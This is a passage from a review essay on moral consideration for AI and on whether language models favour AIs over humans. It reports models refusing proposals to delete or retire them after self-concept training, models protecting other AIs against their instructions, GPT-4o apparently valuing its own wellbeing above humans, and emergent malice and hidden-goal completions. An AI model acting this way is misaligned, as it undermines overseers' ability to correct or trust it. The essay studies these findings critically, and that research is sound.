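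The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second only sentience, and the last two varied both, so some participants read about a Corion that was autonomous but could not feel, and others read about the reverse. Participants then said whether AIs and robots deserve good treatment, whether fairness applies to them, and whether they may harm people. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's *d*. The figures for the last two experiments are approximations calculated from the published test statistics. "N.s." means not statistically significant.

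| Experiment | People | Capacity | Good treatment | Fairness | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 254 | Autonomy | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Second | 256 | Sentience | 0.24 (n.s.) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Third | 741 | Autonomy | 0.22 | 0.14 (n.s.) | 0.24 |
| Third | 741 | Sentience | 0.41 | 0.26 | n.s. |
| Fourth | 1,451 | Autonomy | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Fourth | 1,451 | Sentience | 0.28 | 0.24 | n.s. |

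Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience raises moral consideration more than autonomy does. It did in the last two experiments, which compared them directly, but the difference was modest, and only slight in the fourth. Their meta-analysis gives average effects of 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy. These averages are weak evidence about moral consideration in particular, because they cover seven outcomes, including how much of a mind participants saw in Corion, where the effects were far larger.

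In the fourth experiment, participants showed the least concern for AIs after reading about a version of Corion with neither autonomy nor feelings. Giving Corion either one raised their concern, but giving it both did not reliably raise it further. This partly supports Sytsma and Machery's view that people treat thinking and feeling as separate sources of moral standing. However, participants who read that Corion was autonomous also believed more strongly that it could feel, even when the text said it couldn't, so some of the effect of autonomy may have come from that belief.

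Describing a machine as sentient had a surprisingly small effect on concern for AIs. In the second experiment, the description raised the perceived sentience of Corion from about 6 to 69 out of 100 but moved opinions on the treatment of AIs by only a quarter of a standard deviation. This is partly because participants read about one unusual machine but answered questions about robots and AIs in general, and someone might apologise to Corion but not to a Roomba. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, notes a similar finding from earlier work, in which people granted more consideration to AI with subjective experience than to AI in general, but by less than one might expect.

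Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment. Participants in that experiment read nothing about autonomy and may have assumed that a being with feelings would also follow its own goals. When the researchers described the two traits separately, sentience did not make AI seem more harmful.

Autonomy increased both perceived threat and moral consideration, whereas harmful animals and people lose standing. These results may not conflict, because the stray dog in *Cruel nature* lost standing mainly for its disposition, while Corion showed no sign of malice, even though nobody could fully control it.

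### What the public believes

The Sentience Institute, a research organization where several of the researchers behind these studies work, tracks American opinion on these questions through its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The first wave, in late 2021, had 1,232 respondents, and further samples in 2023 brought the total to 3,500. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) covers the third wave, from November and December 2024. Another wave followed in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

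Of the 1,099 people in the nationally representative 2024 sample, 17% thought that some existing robot or AI was sentient, 45% thought not, and 38% were not sure. The share who thought sentient AI already existed was 18% in the Sentience Institute's 2021 survey, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and about 20% in 2023, so there is no sign of growth on this question. Each of these shares has a margin of error of about two percentage points. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a review of the debate, nevertheless describes a growing public readiness to see current technology as conscious.

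The Sentience Institute found that between 2021 and 2023, respondents came to see existing AIs as having more of a mind and to feel more threatened by them. But it found significant changes in only nine of the 93 comparisons it made between those years.

Many people support moral consideration for machines that can feel. In 2023, 71% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, and 38% supported legal rights for them. A person can hold both views and still think no machine will ever be sentient. In 2024, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some of them may want to spare machines from suffering, and others may fear such machines or dislike the idea.

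In the 2024 wave, 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, also answered the same questions. They were less likely than the other respondents to think that sentient AI already exists (11%, against 17%) and showed less moral concern for AI, although they had more experience with it. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only 4.3% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers could not easily correct for that gap.

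The study of 14 systems, the conjoint experiment and the experiments with Corion all recruited participants through Prolific, so the general public might rate machines somewhat higher than those participants did. The effects of particular features are probably more reliable because they come from comparisons within the same sample, but the public could also weigh those features differently.

Low ratings are also harder to interpret because 38% were unsure. Someone who gives ChatGPT 20 out of 100 may be unsure whether it matters at all, and would then have more reason to change the rating after learning something new about how ChatGPT works.

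## Whether AI models treat humans as their own group

Humans wrote almost all the text that language models learn from, and in most of it the word "we" refers to people. A model that learned to write like its sources might have learned to count humans as its own group. But the same text contains many examples of people favouring their own kind, and post-training teaches the model that it is an AI. A model that combined those two lessons might treat other AIs as its in-group and humans as the out-group. Alternatively, it might have no lasting loyalties and favour whichever group a prompt assigns it to.

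### Why a persona might have human habits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect human habits in a language model. To predict how a story or a forum argument continues, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, a helpful assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

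Some of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. The models also began to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious character would slip flaws into someone's code, so the training makes the model's persona more malicious in general. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is merely obedient, and models trained on such requests do not become malicious.

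Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as secrecy and sarcasm. If they strengthen a pattern that is active when the model reads about sarcastic people, the assistant becomes sarcastic too. The model therefore seems to build its assistant partly from the patterns it uses to represent the human characters it has read about.

Assistants also sometimes talk as if they were human. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which ran a vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human shopkeeper might say this, but it is hard to see why anyone would have trained an assistant to say it.

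If Marks and colleagues are right, an assistant's persona could easily pick up in-group favouritism, since human writing is full of it. But their account leaves open which group it would favour, because the persona is a human-like character that knows it is an AI. They expect it to draw on both the humans and the AIs in its training text, and many fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000, are villains. When researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4 about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues also warn that a persona might come to resent humanity as a whole if it believed humans had mistreated it.

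### How much the account leaves out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains. One extreme possibility is that the underlying model has aims of its own and only plays the assistant, as an actor plays a part. The other is that it has no aims and works like a simulation engine, so any goals belong to the character it simulates. If the first view is right, a persona that sincerely counts humans as "us" is a poor guide to what the system would do in an unusual situation.

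In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. The user would give the assistant a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In variants of the experiment, the same model before post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, or the assistant persona's traits may affect everything the model writes.

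The evidence from inside the models may also be one-sided. Researchers may find patterns from pretraining easier to interpret than patterns the model learned later, which would make the persona look more human than it is. Marks and colleagues also expect much more post-training could make models less like characters, although they saw no sign of this in 2025.

The account is also hard to refute, because human-like behaviour counts as support for it and a model's limited ability to play its part can explain many strange mistakes. It gives researchers a good reason to look for group bias in language models, but they need other experiments to find out whether it exists and whom it favours.

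### Sentences about "us" and "them"

In 2025, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". Nearly all the models with only pretraining wrote more favourably about "we" than about "they", and so did some models with post-training. Selecting the training data carefully reduced the bias, which suggests that the bias came from the data.

This shows that models learn how people talk about groups, but not that a model has a group of its own, because "we" in these sentences could refer to a football club, a family business or a nation. A novelist can write a convincing speech for a patriot without sharing his loyalties. To test whether a model has its own loyalties, researchers have to place it in a group and give it something to distribute.

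### A minimal-group test with AI agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's experiments for AI agents. They created 64 agents, matching the 64 boys in his first experiment, and divided them into two groups. In each trial, an agent split points between two recipients by choosing one of thirteen columns in a matrix. Low columns favoured one recipient, high columns the other, and column 7 was the midpoint. Every gain for one recipient was a loss for the other, and three sets of matrices varied how much the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained.

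The table shows the average choice when the gain and the loss were equal. Where the recipients came from different groups, a low number means the agent favoured its own group.

| Recipients | Average column |
|---|---|
| Both from the same group | about 6.9 |
| One from each group, both agents | 4.17 |
| One from each group, the other group said to be human | 6.72 |

When everyone was an agent, the agents' choices moved almost three columns towards their own group, and the bias was statistically significant in all three sets of matrices. When the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, there was no significant bias in any set. The paper's title therefore overstates this result, since the agents discriminated against other agents but not against humans. But the bias returned when agents came to doubt that the others were human.

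Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents had absorbed group bias from human text, and that a separate norm of treating humans fairly held it back. This is plausible, but the equal treatment has other possible explanations. The agents may have counted humans as part of their own group, or recognised a test of whether AIs discriminate against people. They may also have treated points as worth more to a human than to a program, which could have cancelled out a bias towards their own group. Researchers could investigate by having agents divide points between a human and an AI when neither belongs to the agent's group.

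The prompts also presented the agents as students. A model playing a student may have favoured its group because a student would, in which case its choices are weak evidence of how AIs regard each other. If the agents ran on copies of the same model, 64 of them provide much less independent evidence than 64 boys.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as both favouritism towards the in-group and derogation of the out-group, but their matrices, like Tajfel's, cannot separate the two. A game with help and harm as separate options, like Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv's, could show whether agents are as reluctant to do harm as most people were in that study.

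### Speaking as one of us

Researchers can also study group membership by looking at how models talk about themselves, without assigning them to a group. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from six companies against a code of conduct for chatbots. One rule forbids words such as "we" and "ours" when they imply that the chatbot is human. Another requires a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI if the user seems to take it for a person. The researchers worry that users who see a chatbot as human may become attached to it and follow harmful advice.

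The study used 969 opening messages. About a third were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were versions that other models had rewritten to make a violation more likely. Each model tested replied to every message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the replies broke the rules. When the message was about parenting, the models broke the rule on human pronouns 92% of the time on average. Human parents often write about "our children", and the models presumably learned to do the same.

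The researchers tested a message for a rule only if at least one earlier model had broken that rule when answering it, so the 92% doesn't measure how often models speak as humans in general. The figure may also rest on few examples, since fewer than 70 of the messages were about parenting.

The best and worst models differed by 39 percentage points on the pronoun rule. This large difference suggests that developers can change how a model refers to itself. But the difference was above 50 points for each of the other eight rules. Models from different companies may resemble each other more in this habit because they learned it from similar text.

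The judgments were fairly reliable. In a small check of replies rated for human pronouns, two people agreed with each other on 95% of the replies, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people on 87.5%.

Even a reliable count of pronouns is weak evidence of loyalty. A doctor who writes that "our bodies need sleep" is following a convention of health advice, and "your human bodies" would sound odd even from a machine. The models also failed to disclose that they were AIs in 63% of checks on that rule, but a model that answers a lonely user like a friend may just be continuing the conversation in the usual way. Correcting these habits would not make a model care less about people, just as a foreigner may risk her life for her neighbours without ever saying "we" when she talks about them.

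### What "I" refers to

People in Tajfel's experiments knew who they were before they learned which group they belonged to. It is less clear what "I" refers to when a language model writes it. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) considers five possibilities: the file of trained parameters, the process currently running, the family of related models, a goal, or a set of preferences. It cites *The Artificial Self* (Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2026) for the idea that a model might identify with its whole lineage.

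Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on each of these self-conceptions, using 1,200 short questions and answers for each. The answers described what the model was and when it would cease to exist, but included no wishes, values or plans. The researchers then gave the models hypothetical choices. In one set, a maintainer proposed permanently ending one part of the model's existence, for example by deleting its parameters or retiring its family.

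After training, the models were more likely to refuse proposals that would end what they had learned to identify with. Refusals rose by 45 percentage points for models that identified with their parameters, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for a goal. But models that identified with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse changes to anything else. A plain description of what a model is can therefore change what it tries to protect, at least in its answers.

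Before this training, the same models showed little loyalty to their own kind, even to exact copies of themselves. They identified an exact copy as themselves in less than 1% of their answers. They approved being replaced by an unrelated model 58% of the time, compared with 47% for an exact copy. When they could set up a more capable successor, they chose to have it follow the human operator 96% of the time and to make it a continuation of themselves only 4% of the time. This counts against the idea that models naturally treat other AIs as their own group.

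Hao and Ho tested only what models said they would choose, and they trained each variant once. None of the five self-conceptions included humans, and no scenario set AIs against humans as groups. A useful experiment would train a model on statements that it belongs to human civilization. If it then protected people as the other models protected their families, those statements would have widened its in-group, much as Levine's researchers tried to do with football fans.

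Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes close to such a description. It states that Claude need not feel like an outsider to human civilization, or view humans and AIs as two opposing camps, but it also acknowledges that Claude is new and nonhuman. This combination resembles what worked for Hornsey and Hogg's students, who were reminded of both the larger group and their smaller one. Marks and colleagues think that the document helps to create Claude's character as well as describing it, and Hao and Ho's results make this more plausible. But the constitution is evidence of what Anthropic hopes for, and whether Claude treats humans as its own group when that means giving something up remains to be tested.

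### A taste for model-written text

Models that favour AIs over humans might also favour what AIs produce. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having language models choose between two advertisements for the same product, one written by a human and one by a language model. The models also chose between human-written and model-written abstracts of scientific papers. They were not told who had written which text, and they saw each pair in both orders because some of them tended to pick whichever came first.

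The models usually chose the text written by a language model. In the final version of the study, published in 2025, five models both wrote and judged the texts, and the researchers added film summaries. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis, found that all five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions only 36% of the time.

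The human judges help test whether GPT-4 simply writes better advertisements. If it does, people should have preferred its descriptions too, and they did not. The results for scientific papers are less clear. In the 2024 version, people chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may partly have been responding to quality. The human judges in that version were a few research assistants, whose tastes may differ from those of shoppers or scientists.

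Laurito and colleagues interpret the results for products as discrimination against humans. They modelled their study on experiments in which employers receive job applications that are identical except for a Swedish-sounding or Arabic-sounding name. But Laurito and colleagues changed the text and gave no name. An employer who rejects an application because of an Arabic name is responding to the applicant's group, whereas a model that picks GPT-4's advertisement may be responding only to how it is written.

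### Whether models favour their own text

Żatuchin used the 2025 data to test for a narrower preference, that of each model for its own writing. A model with this preference should choose its own text over a human's more often than it chooses another model's text over a human's. The extra preference for its own text is the difference between the average rates of these two choices. Some models write more appealing text, and some judges like model-written text more in general, but these differences balance out because all five models judged text by all five.

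| Type of text | Chose its own over a human's | Chose another model's over a human's | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 points | .24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 points | .74 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 points | .07 |

To calculate the *p*-values, Żatuchin paired the five writers with the five judges in all 120 possible ways, each time treating the paired judge as the writer's "own" model. For product descriptions, 29 of the 120 pairings produced a difference at least as large as the real one, which gives a *p*-value of about .24. Mismatched pairs produced a difference that large too often for the result to be evidence of loyalty.

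Across all three types of text, models favoured their own writing by 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis had about a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point preference, so a large preference is unlikely in these models, but a small one is possible. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges a commercial interest in the question, although the calculations use the original researchers' public data.

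Other studies that Żatuchin reviews have mixed results. When 20 models judged pairs of answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. Several studies found that models gave higher marks to models from the same family, by about 3 to 12 points. Another found that models prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. This could explain a shared taste among models, because those trained on similar data can probably predict each other's writing easily.

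Two individuals can share a taste without belonging to the same group. Deschrijver and Ramsey found that people give more to someone who merely made the same estimate of a number of dots, and models may likewise favour text that resembles what they would have written. Liking a style also has little to do with moral standing. An editor who prefers short sentences, for example, doesn't think that harming someone who writes long ones matters less.

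Someone who writes her own job application could lose to a rival who used a chatbot, even if the model that reads both cannot identify who wrote them, and the reason may not matter to her. Laurito and colleagues warn that people could, in effect, have to pay for access to a language model to take part in the market. They also expect small disadvantages to accumulate, as happens with other kinds of discrimination.

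### When the model knows the author

Researchers can test a model for loyalty by keeping a text the same and changing who the model is told wrote it. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin did this in 2025 with passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many ways, and with versions by GPT-4. Some passages had correct author labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. Both people and language models preferred passages labelled as human-written, and the label's effect was more than twice as large for the models.

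Models therefore seem to prefer AI writing when they aren't told who wrote it, and human writing when they are. The texts may explain part of this difference, since advertisements and experimental literature call for different qualities. But the difference is hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to AIs, which should have made the AI label an advantage.

It is also unclear whether the models were being loyal to humans. Many people regard AI writing as soulless, and a model trained on their writing could have learned to repeat that opinion. Post-training may also encourage assistants to be modest about what AI can do. Either influence could lead a model to favor human writing without the desire to support other humans that a person with the same preference may have.

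Labels can also lead models to favour themselves. Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji reported in 2025 that popular chatbots associated positive words with their own names and companies more than with their competitors'. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the models through a programming interface, where the models often did not identify themselves correctly. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured the other model.

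This resembles the minimal-group experiments, in which a boy favoured overestimators because someone had told him he was one. It is evidence that models favour an identity they have been assigned, in this case one brand of AI over others. A model that does this may not favour AIs in general, just as someone devoted to her own company may have no particular sympathy for companies. The result also suggests that what a model is told about itself can matter more than which model it is. If the same holds for larger groups, a developer or user might be able to include humans in a model's in-group, or exclude them from it, with a few sentences.

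The best evidence of favouritism between AIs comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). It reports that every model it evaluated sometimes protected another AI even when this meant acting against its instructions, and did so more if that AI had been cooperative. However, a persona with human habits might protect any helpful colleague, human or AI.

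## How AI models weigh human minds and lives

A language model might protect people without counting them as members of its own group. People often protect animals because they think animals can feel, and a model trained on human writing could have learned to do the same. It would then give humans a lot of weight as long as it attributed rich minds to them, but it might give even more weight to anything that seemed to have a richer mind, including a future AI.

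### How much mind models attribute to humans

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in animals, machines and natural things such as the ocean. The models were a version of Llama 3 and two versions of Gemma 2, all from 2024. The researchers added questions about chatbots and humans, and also asked each model whether it was conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it had a soul. The models answered every question on a scale from 0 to 10.

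They then suppressed a pattern in the models' internal activity that is tied to safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Separately, they strengthened a pattern that distinguishes claiming to be conscious from denying it. They found this pattern using example answers from *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a study of the preferences of models that claim to be conscious. The table shows the average ratings, along with those of 500 Americans who answered the questionnaire in 2023.

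| Target | Unaltered models | Safety pattern suppressed | Consciousness pattern strengthened | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |

Both changes raised every rating except that for humans, which did not change significantly. The unaltered models nearly matched the Americans' ratings of chatbots, natural things and technology, but rated animals more than two points lower. Kim and colleagues conclude that training models not to claim to have minds also leads them to attribute less mind to animals, without changing how they rate humans. This is plausible, but the researchers compared the models with altered copies of themselves, not with models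 that had never had safety training. They also acknowledge that they have not shown that claims about consciousness cause the other changes.

Strengthening the pattern raised the models' ratings of themselves but left their ratings of humans about the same. The unaltered models rated humans 4.83 points above themselves, while the models with the strengthened pattern rated humans only 0.07 points above themselves. The exact gap means little because the two ratings came from different questions, but the altered models also rated technology almost the same as humans. They gave people, oceans and machines about 7 each, so they may have stopped distinguishing between them rather than come to believe that they all have minds. Their performance on reasoning tests did not suffer, so this was not a general breakdown.

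The researchers suggest that the altered models were biased towards things like themselves, because their ratings of chatbots and technology rose furthest above human ratings. However, the models with the strengthened pattern rated natural things 4.63 points higher than the Americans did, and chatbots 4.38 points higher. Natural things such as oceans are not much like a language model, so a bias towards AIs does not explain the results well.

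### One person or a hundred dogs

Attributing a mind to a being is different from giving weight to its life. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested what models say about the treatment of animals and whom they would save. The first test was a benchmark of 1,003 statements in which a user mentions using an animal, for example by praising the durability of buffalo-hide boots. Seventeen models classified each statement as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable.

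On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur most often (49%) and for meat least often (28%), in line with Western customs. The 86% is weak evidence that the models can recognize speciesism, because every statement in the benchmark was meant to be speciesist, and a model that labeled everything speciesist would have scored 100%. The 34% is hard to interpret without human answers for comparison, since most people also see nothing wrong with wearing leather.

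Seven models then took tests that psychologists had already given to people. On the Speciesism Scale, they scored between 1.8 and 3.3 out of 7, against about 3.6 for Americans. But in a hypothetical where two boats were sinking and they could save only one, the models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs. They preferred the human more strongly than adults did, and far more strongly than children did.

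Earlier models also put humans first more consistently than people do. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested them on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Being human rather than an animal raised a character's chance of survival by more than 90 percentage points when models in the GPT-4 family chose, and by about 60 when people did. But these models also exaggerated people's preferences for saving women and those who obey the law. They may therefore turn any common human preference into something close to a rule, rather than favor humans in particular.

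### Cognitive capacity

The models behaved quite differently in a test that separated species from mental ability. Jotautaitė and colleagues reused Caviola's dilemmas, in which there is only enough medicine for one of two dying patients. The human and chimpanzee patients could have higher or lower mental ability but could suffer equally.

| Patients | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee, equal capacity | All neutral | Favoured the human |
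| Chimpanzee more capable | Five favoured the chimpanzee, two neutral | Favoured the human |
| Human more capable | Six favoured the human | Favoured the human |
| Two humans or two chimpanzees, one more capable | Nearly all favoured the more capable | Slightly favoured the more capable |

The researchers tentatively suggest that models give less weight to species than people do, and more to cognitive capacity. On this view, models save one human over a hundred dogs because they assume that humans have far greater capacities. A model that added up the capacities of everyone in a boat would have to rate one human above a hundred dogs combined. Alternatively, a model may treat one life with greater capacities as outweighing any number of lives with lesser ones. The researchers also point out that a human might have longer left to live, or have children who depend on them.

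The dilemmas themselves might also have produced the models' apparent preference. They described two patients who differed in cognitive capacity and asked which to save, so that difference was an obvious basis for choosing. Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that a model might respond the same way to a difference that clearly has no moral importance, if the description drew attention to it. They also assume that the models' training data included these psychological tests, so the models may have learned which answers seem enlightened.

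Cognitive capacity also cannot explain how models write about different animals. The researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models did so without objecting 59% of the time when the animals were pigs, cows and chickens, but objected 95% of the time when they were cats, dogs or dolphins. These responses seem to reflect which animals Westerners eat rather than how intelligent the animals are. A model can therefore follow something like a rule based on cognitive capacity in one task and follow custom in another.

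### Whether a capacity rule would put AIs above humans

A future AI might exceed every human in reasoning, memory and planning. If models do give priority to the more capable being, and apply that rule consistently, they would save that AI before a person, just as five of the seven models saved the more capable chimpanzee.

However, several rules fit the results with chimpanzees, and they imply different weights for AI. Suppose capacity is 2 at the lower level in the dilemmas, 4 at the higher level, 10 for an ordinary adult and 100 for a future AI. These numbers are invented, but both levels in the dilemmas are below an ordinary adult's. The table shows how much weight each being would get under four possible rules.

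| Rule | Lower level | Higher level | Ordinary adult | AI that can feel | AI that cannot feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity without limit | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Capacity up to 10 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Capacity without limit, only if the being can feel | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Capacity up to 10, only if the being can feel | 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All four rules favour the more capable patient in the medicine dilemmas. A threshold at 10 makes no difference because neither patient reaches it, and a condition about feeling makes no difference because both can suffer. The results therefore can't show whether a model would rank a person below a more capable AI. Researchers could test this by describing beings more capable than an ordinary adult, only some of which can feel.

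A threshold would match how most people think about each other. Few people believe that doctors should save a brilliant physicist before an average one, since both have enough ability to count fully. But most of the models preferred the more capable of two humans even at levels of ability below an ordinary adult's, so if they have a threshold, it is too high to include everyone. A person with a severe mental disability could lose out under any of the four rules, even with no AI involved.

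If a model holds that only beings that can feel matter morally, this protects humans only while the model denies that AIs can feel. Kim and colleagues' unaltered models rated their own sentience at 2.12 out of 10, but the rating rose to 7.02 when the researchers strengthened the consciousness pattern. Developers could presumably also train a model to believe that AIs can feel, and if an AI really could, that belief would be correct. A threshold above which all beings count equally is safer for humans because it does not depend on what AIs are like. An AI that could feel would then count as much as a person, however capable it became.

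More direct evidence comes from *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which asked twelve models from 2024 and 2025 whether to sacrifice an android, a human-like robot, to save a human. Each model answered 118 times and chose to save the human in 94% to 100% of its answers. This counts against the idea that these models already put machines first. But the researchers did not vary how capable the android was, so a model might have put the human first because it judged that the human had the richer mind.

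### Exchange rates

A model's choice between one human and one android shows which it ranks higher, but not by how much. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of one good a model would give up for another, for example how it would trade years of healthy life for a person against years of healthy life for an AI.

They began with forced choices. The model read two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and said which state of the world it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Because models don't always give the same answer, the utility of an outcome *x* is a bell curve with an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

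P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the result into a probability. If the two averages are equal, Φ(0) = 0.5, so the model is equally likely to choose either. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the model's answers.

The researchers next looked at how utility changes with quantity. For each good *X*, they fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*,

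where *N* is the number of units and ln is the natural logarithm. The curve flattens as *N* grows, so going from 1 year to 2 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 20. The exchange rate between two goods comes from finding the amounts that have equal utility.

Suppose a model's choices give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.0 for healthy years for a teacher, and *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 for healthy years for an AI. Ten years for the AI have a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.5 = 1.65. For the teacher, 0.5 ln(*N*) + 1.0 = 1.65 when *N* is about 3.7. The model therefore values 3.7 years for the teacher as much as 10 for the AI, an exchange rate of 2.7 to 1. When the two curves have the same slope, this rate is the same at every quantity:

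exchange rate = e^((*b* for the teacher − *b* for the AI) / *a*).

The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope because the slope is in the exponent. If *a* were 0.2 for both goods instead of 0.5, the rate would be e^2.5, or about 12 to 1. But with a variance of 0.5 for each outcome, the model would still choose one year for the teacher over one year for the AI 69% of the time. A modest preference can therefore produce a very large exchange rate if the model's choices depend little on quantity.

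### GPT-4o and its own wellbeing

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans, including a middle-class American, which they called a sign of selfishness. It also valued other AIs above certain people. In a comparison of lives saved in different countries, it valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

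They also found that larger models' choices were consistent. A model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* is inconsistent if it also prefers *z* to *x*. The largest models did this less than 1% of the time, much less often than if they had answered at random. But a model's answers to one kind of question might be consistent and still all change together if researchers asked the question differently.

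One reason for doubt is that the question about GPT-4o's own wellbeing used the word "you". Most texts that address the reader as "you" address a human, so the model may have answered partly as a person would. A critic found in a small check that a related model, GPT-4o mini, valued healthy years much more for "you" than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least for an AI described the same way without the word "you". It is also unclear what a year of healthy life would be for a program that is neither alive nor ill.

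This ambiguity doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked other AIs above certain people. But people also rank murderers below apple trees, which doesn't show that they rank trees above humans in general. The result would be more worrying if GPT-4o had also ranked the AIs above people there was no reason to dislike.

### Changing the wording

The same critic reran the experiments on human lives with the researchers' code. GPT-4o mini often chose to receive $30 when the alternative was saving someone from a terminal illness. Its explanation was that it would benefit directly from the money, and it did not seem to take into account that the patient would die. The critic suspected that the models were choosing between two pieces of news, and news that someone somewhere has recovered is not surprising.

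He therefore reworded the options to say that saving one group meant the other would die. In his reruns, this cut GPT-4o's rate from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The order of the groups stayed the same. The researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world, not mutually exclusive rescues, and that rates also moved much closer to one when models could reason before answering. Their reply defends the method but weakens its most alarming conclusion, because readers told that a model trades ten lives for one will assume the model was told that ten people would die.

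Other researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option and found that it consistently valued people's lives equally, whatever their nationality. The exchange-rate researchers argue that forced choices already allow for indifference. Every pair appears in both orders, so an indifferent model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time. But a model that values two lives equally might instead use nationality to break the tie. If it considered how many lives were at stake, it would still save eleven people over ten, and its exchange rate would stay close to one. If it mostly ignored the number of lives, the tie-breaker could produce an extreme rate.

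*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested models for social bias with and without a neutral third option, and adding it rarely changed the measured bias by more than 5 percentage points. However, in direct comparisons, that option was "Prefer not to answer", which is different from saying that the two groups matter equally, so these results do not refute the finding about GPT-4o.

Models' answers to other moral questions also depend on the format. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that models systematically accept different limits on rights on a rating scale than in open-ended answers. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024), GPT-4 ranked harassment as the least serious of several wrongs when asked directly. Its judgments in dilemmas implied a different ranking of harassment and abuse, and it isn't clear which ranking, if either,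 reflects the model's real view.

### Later models

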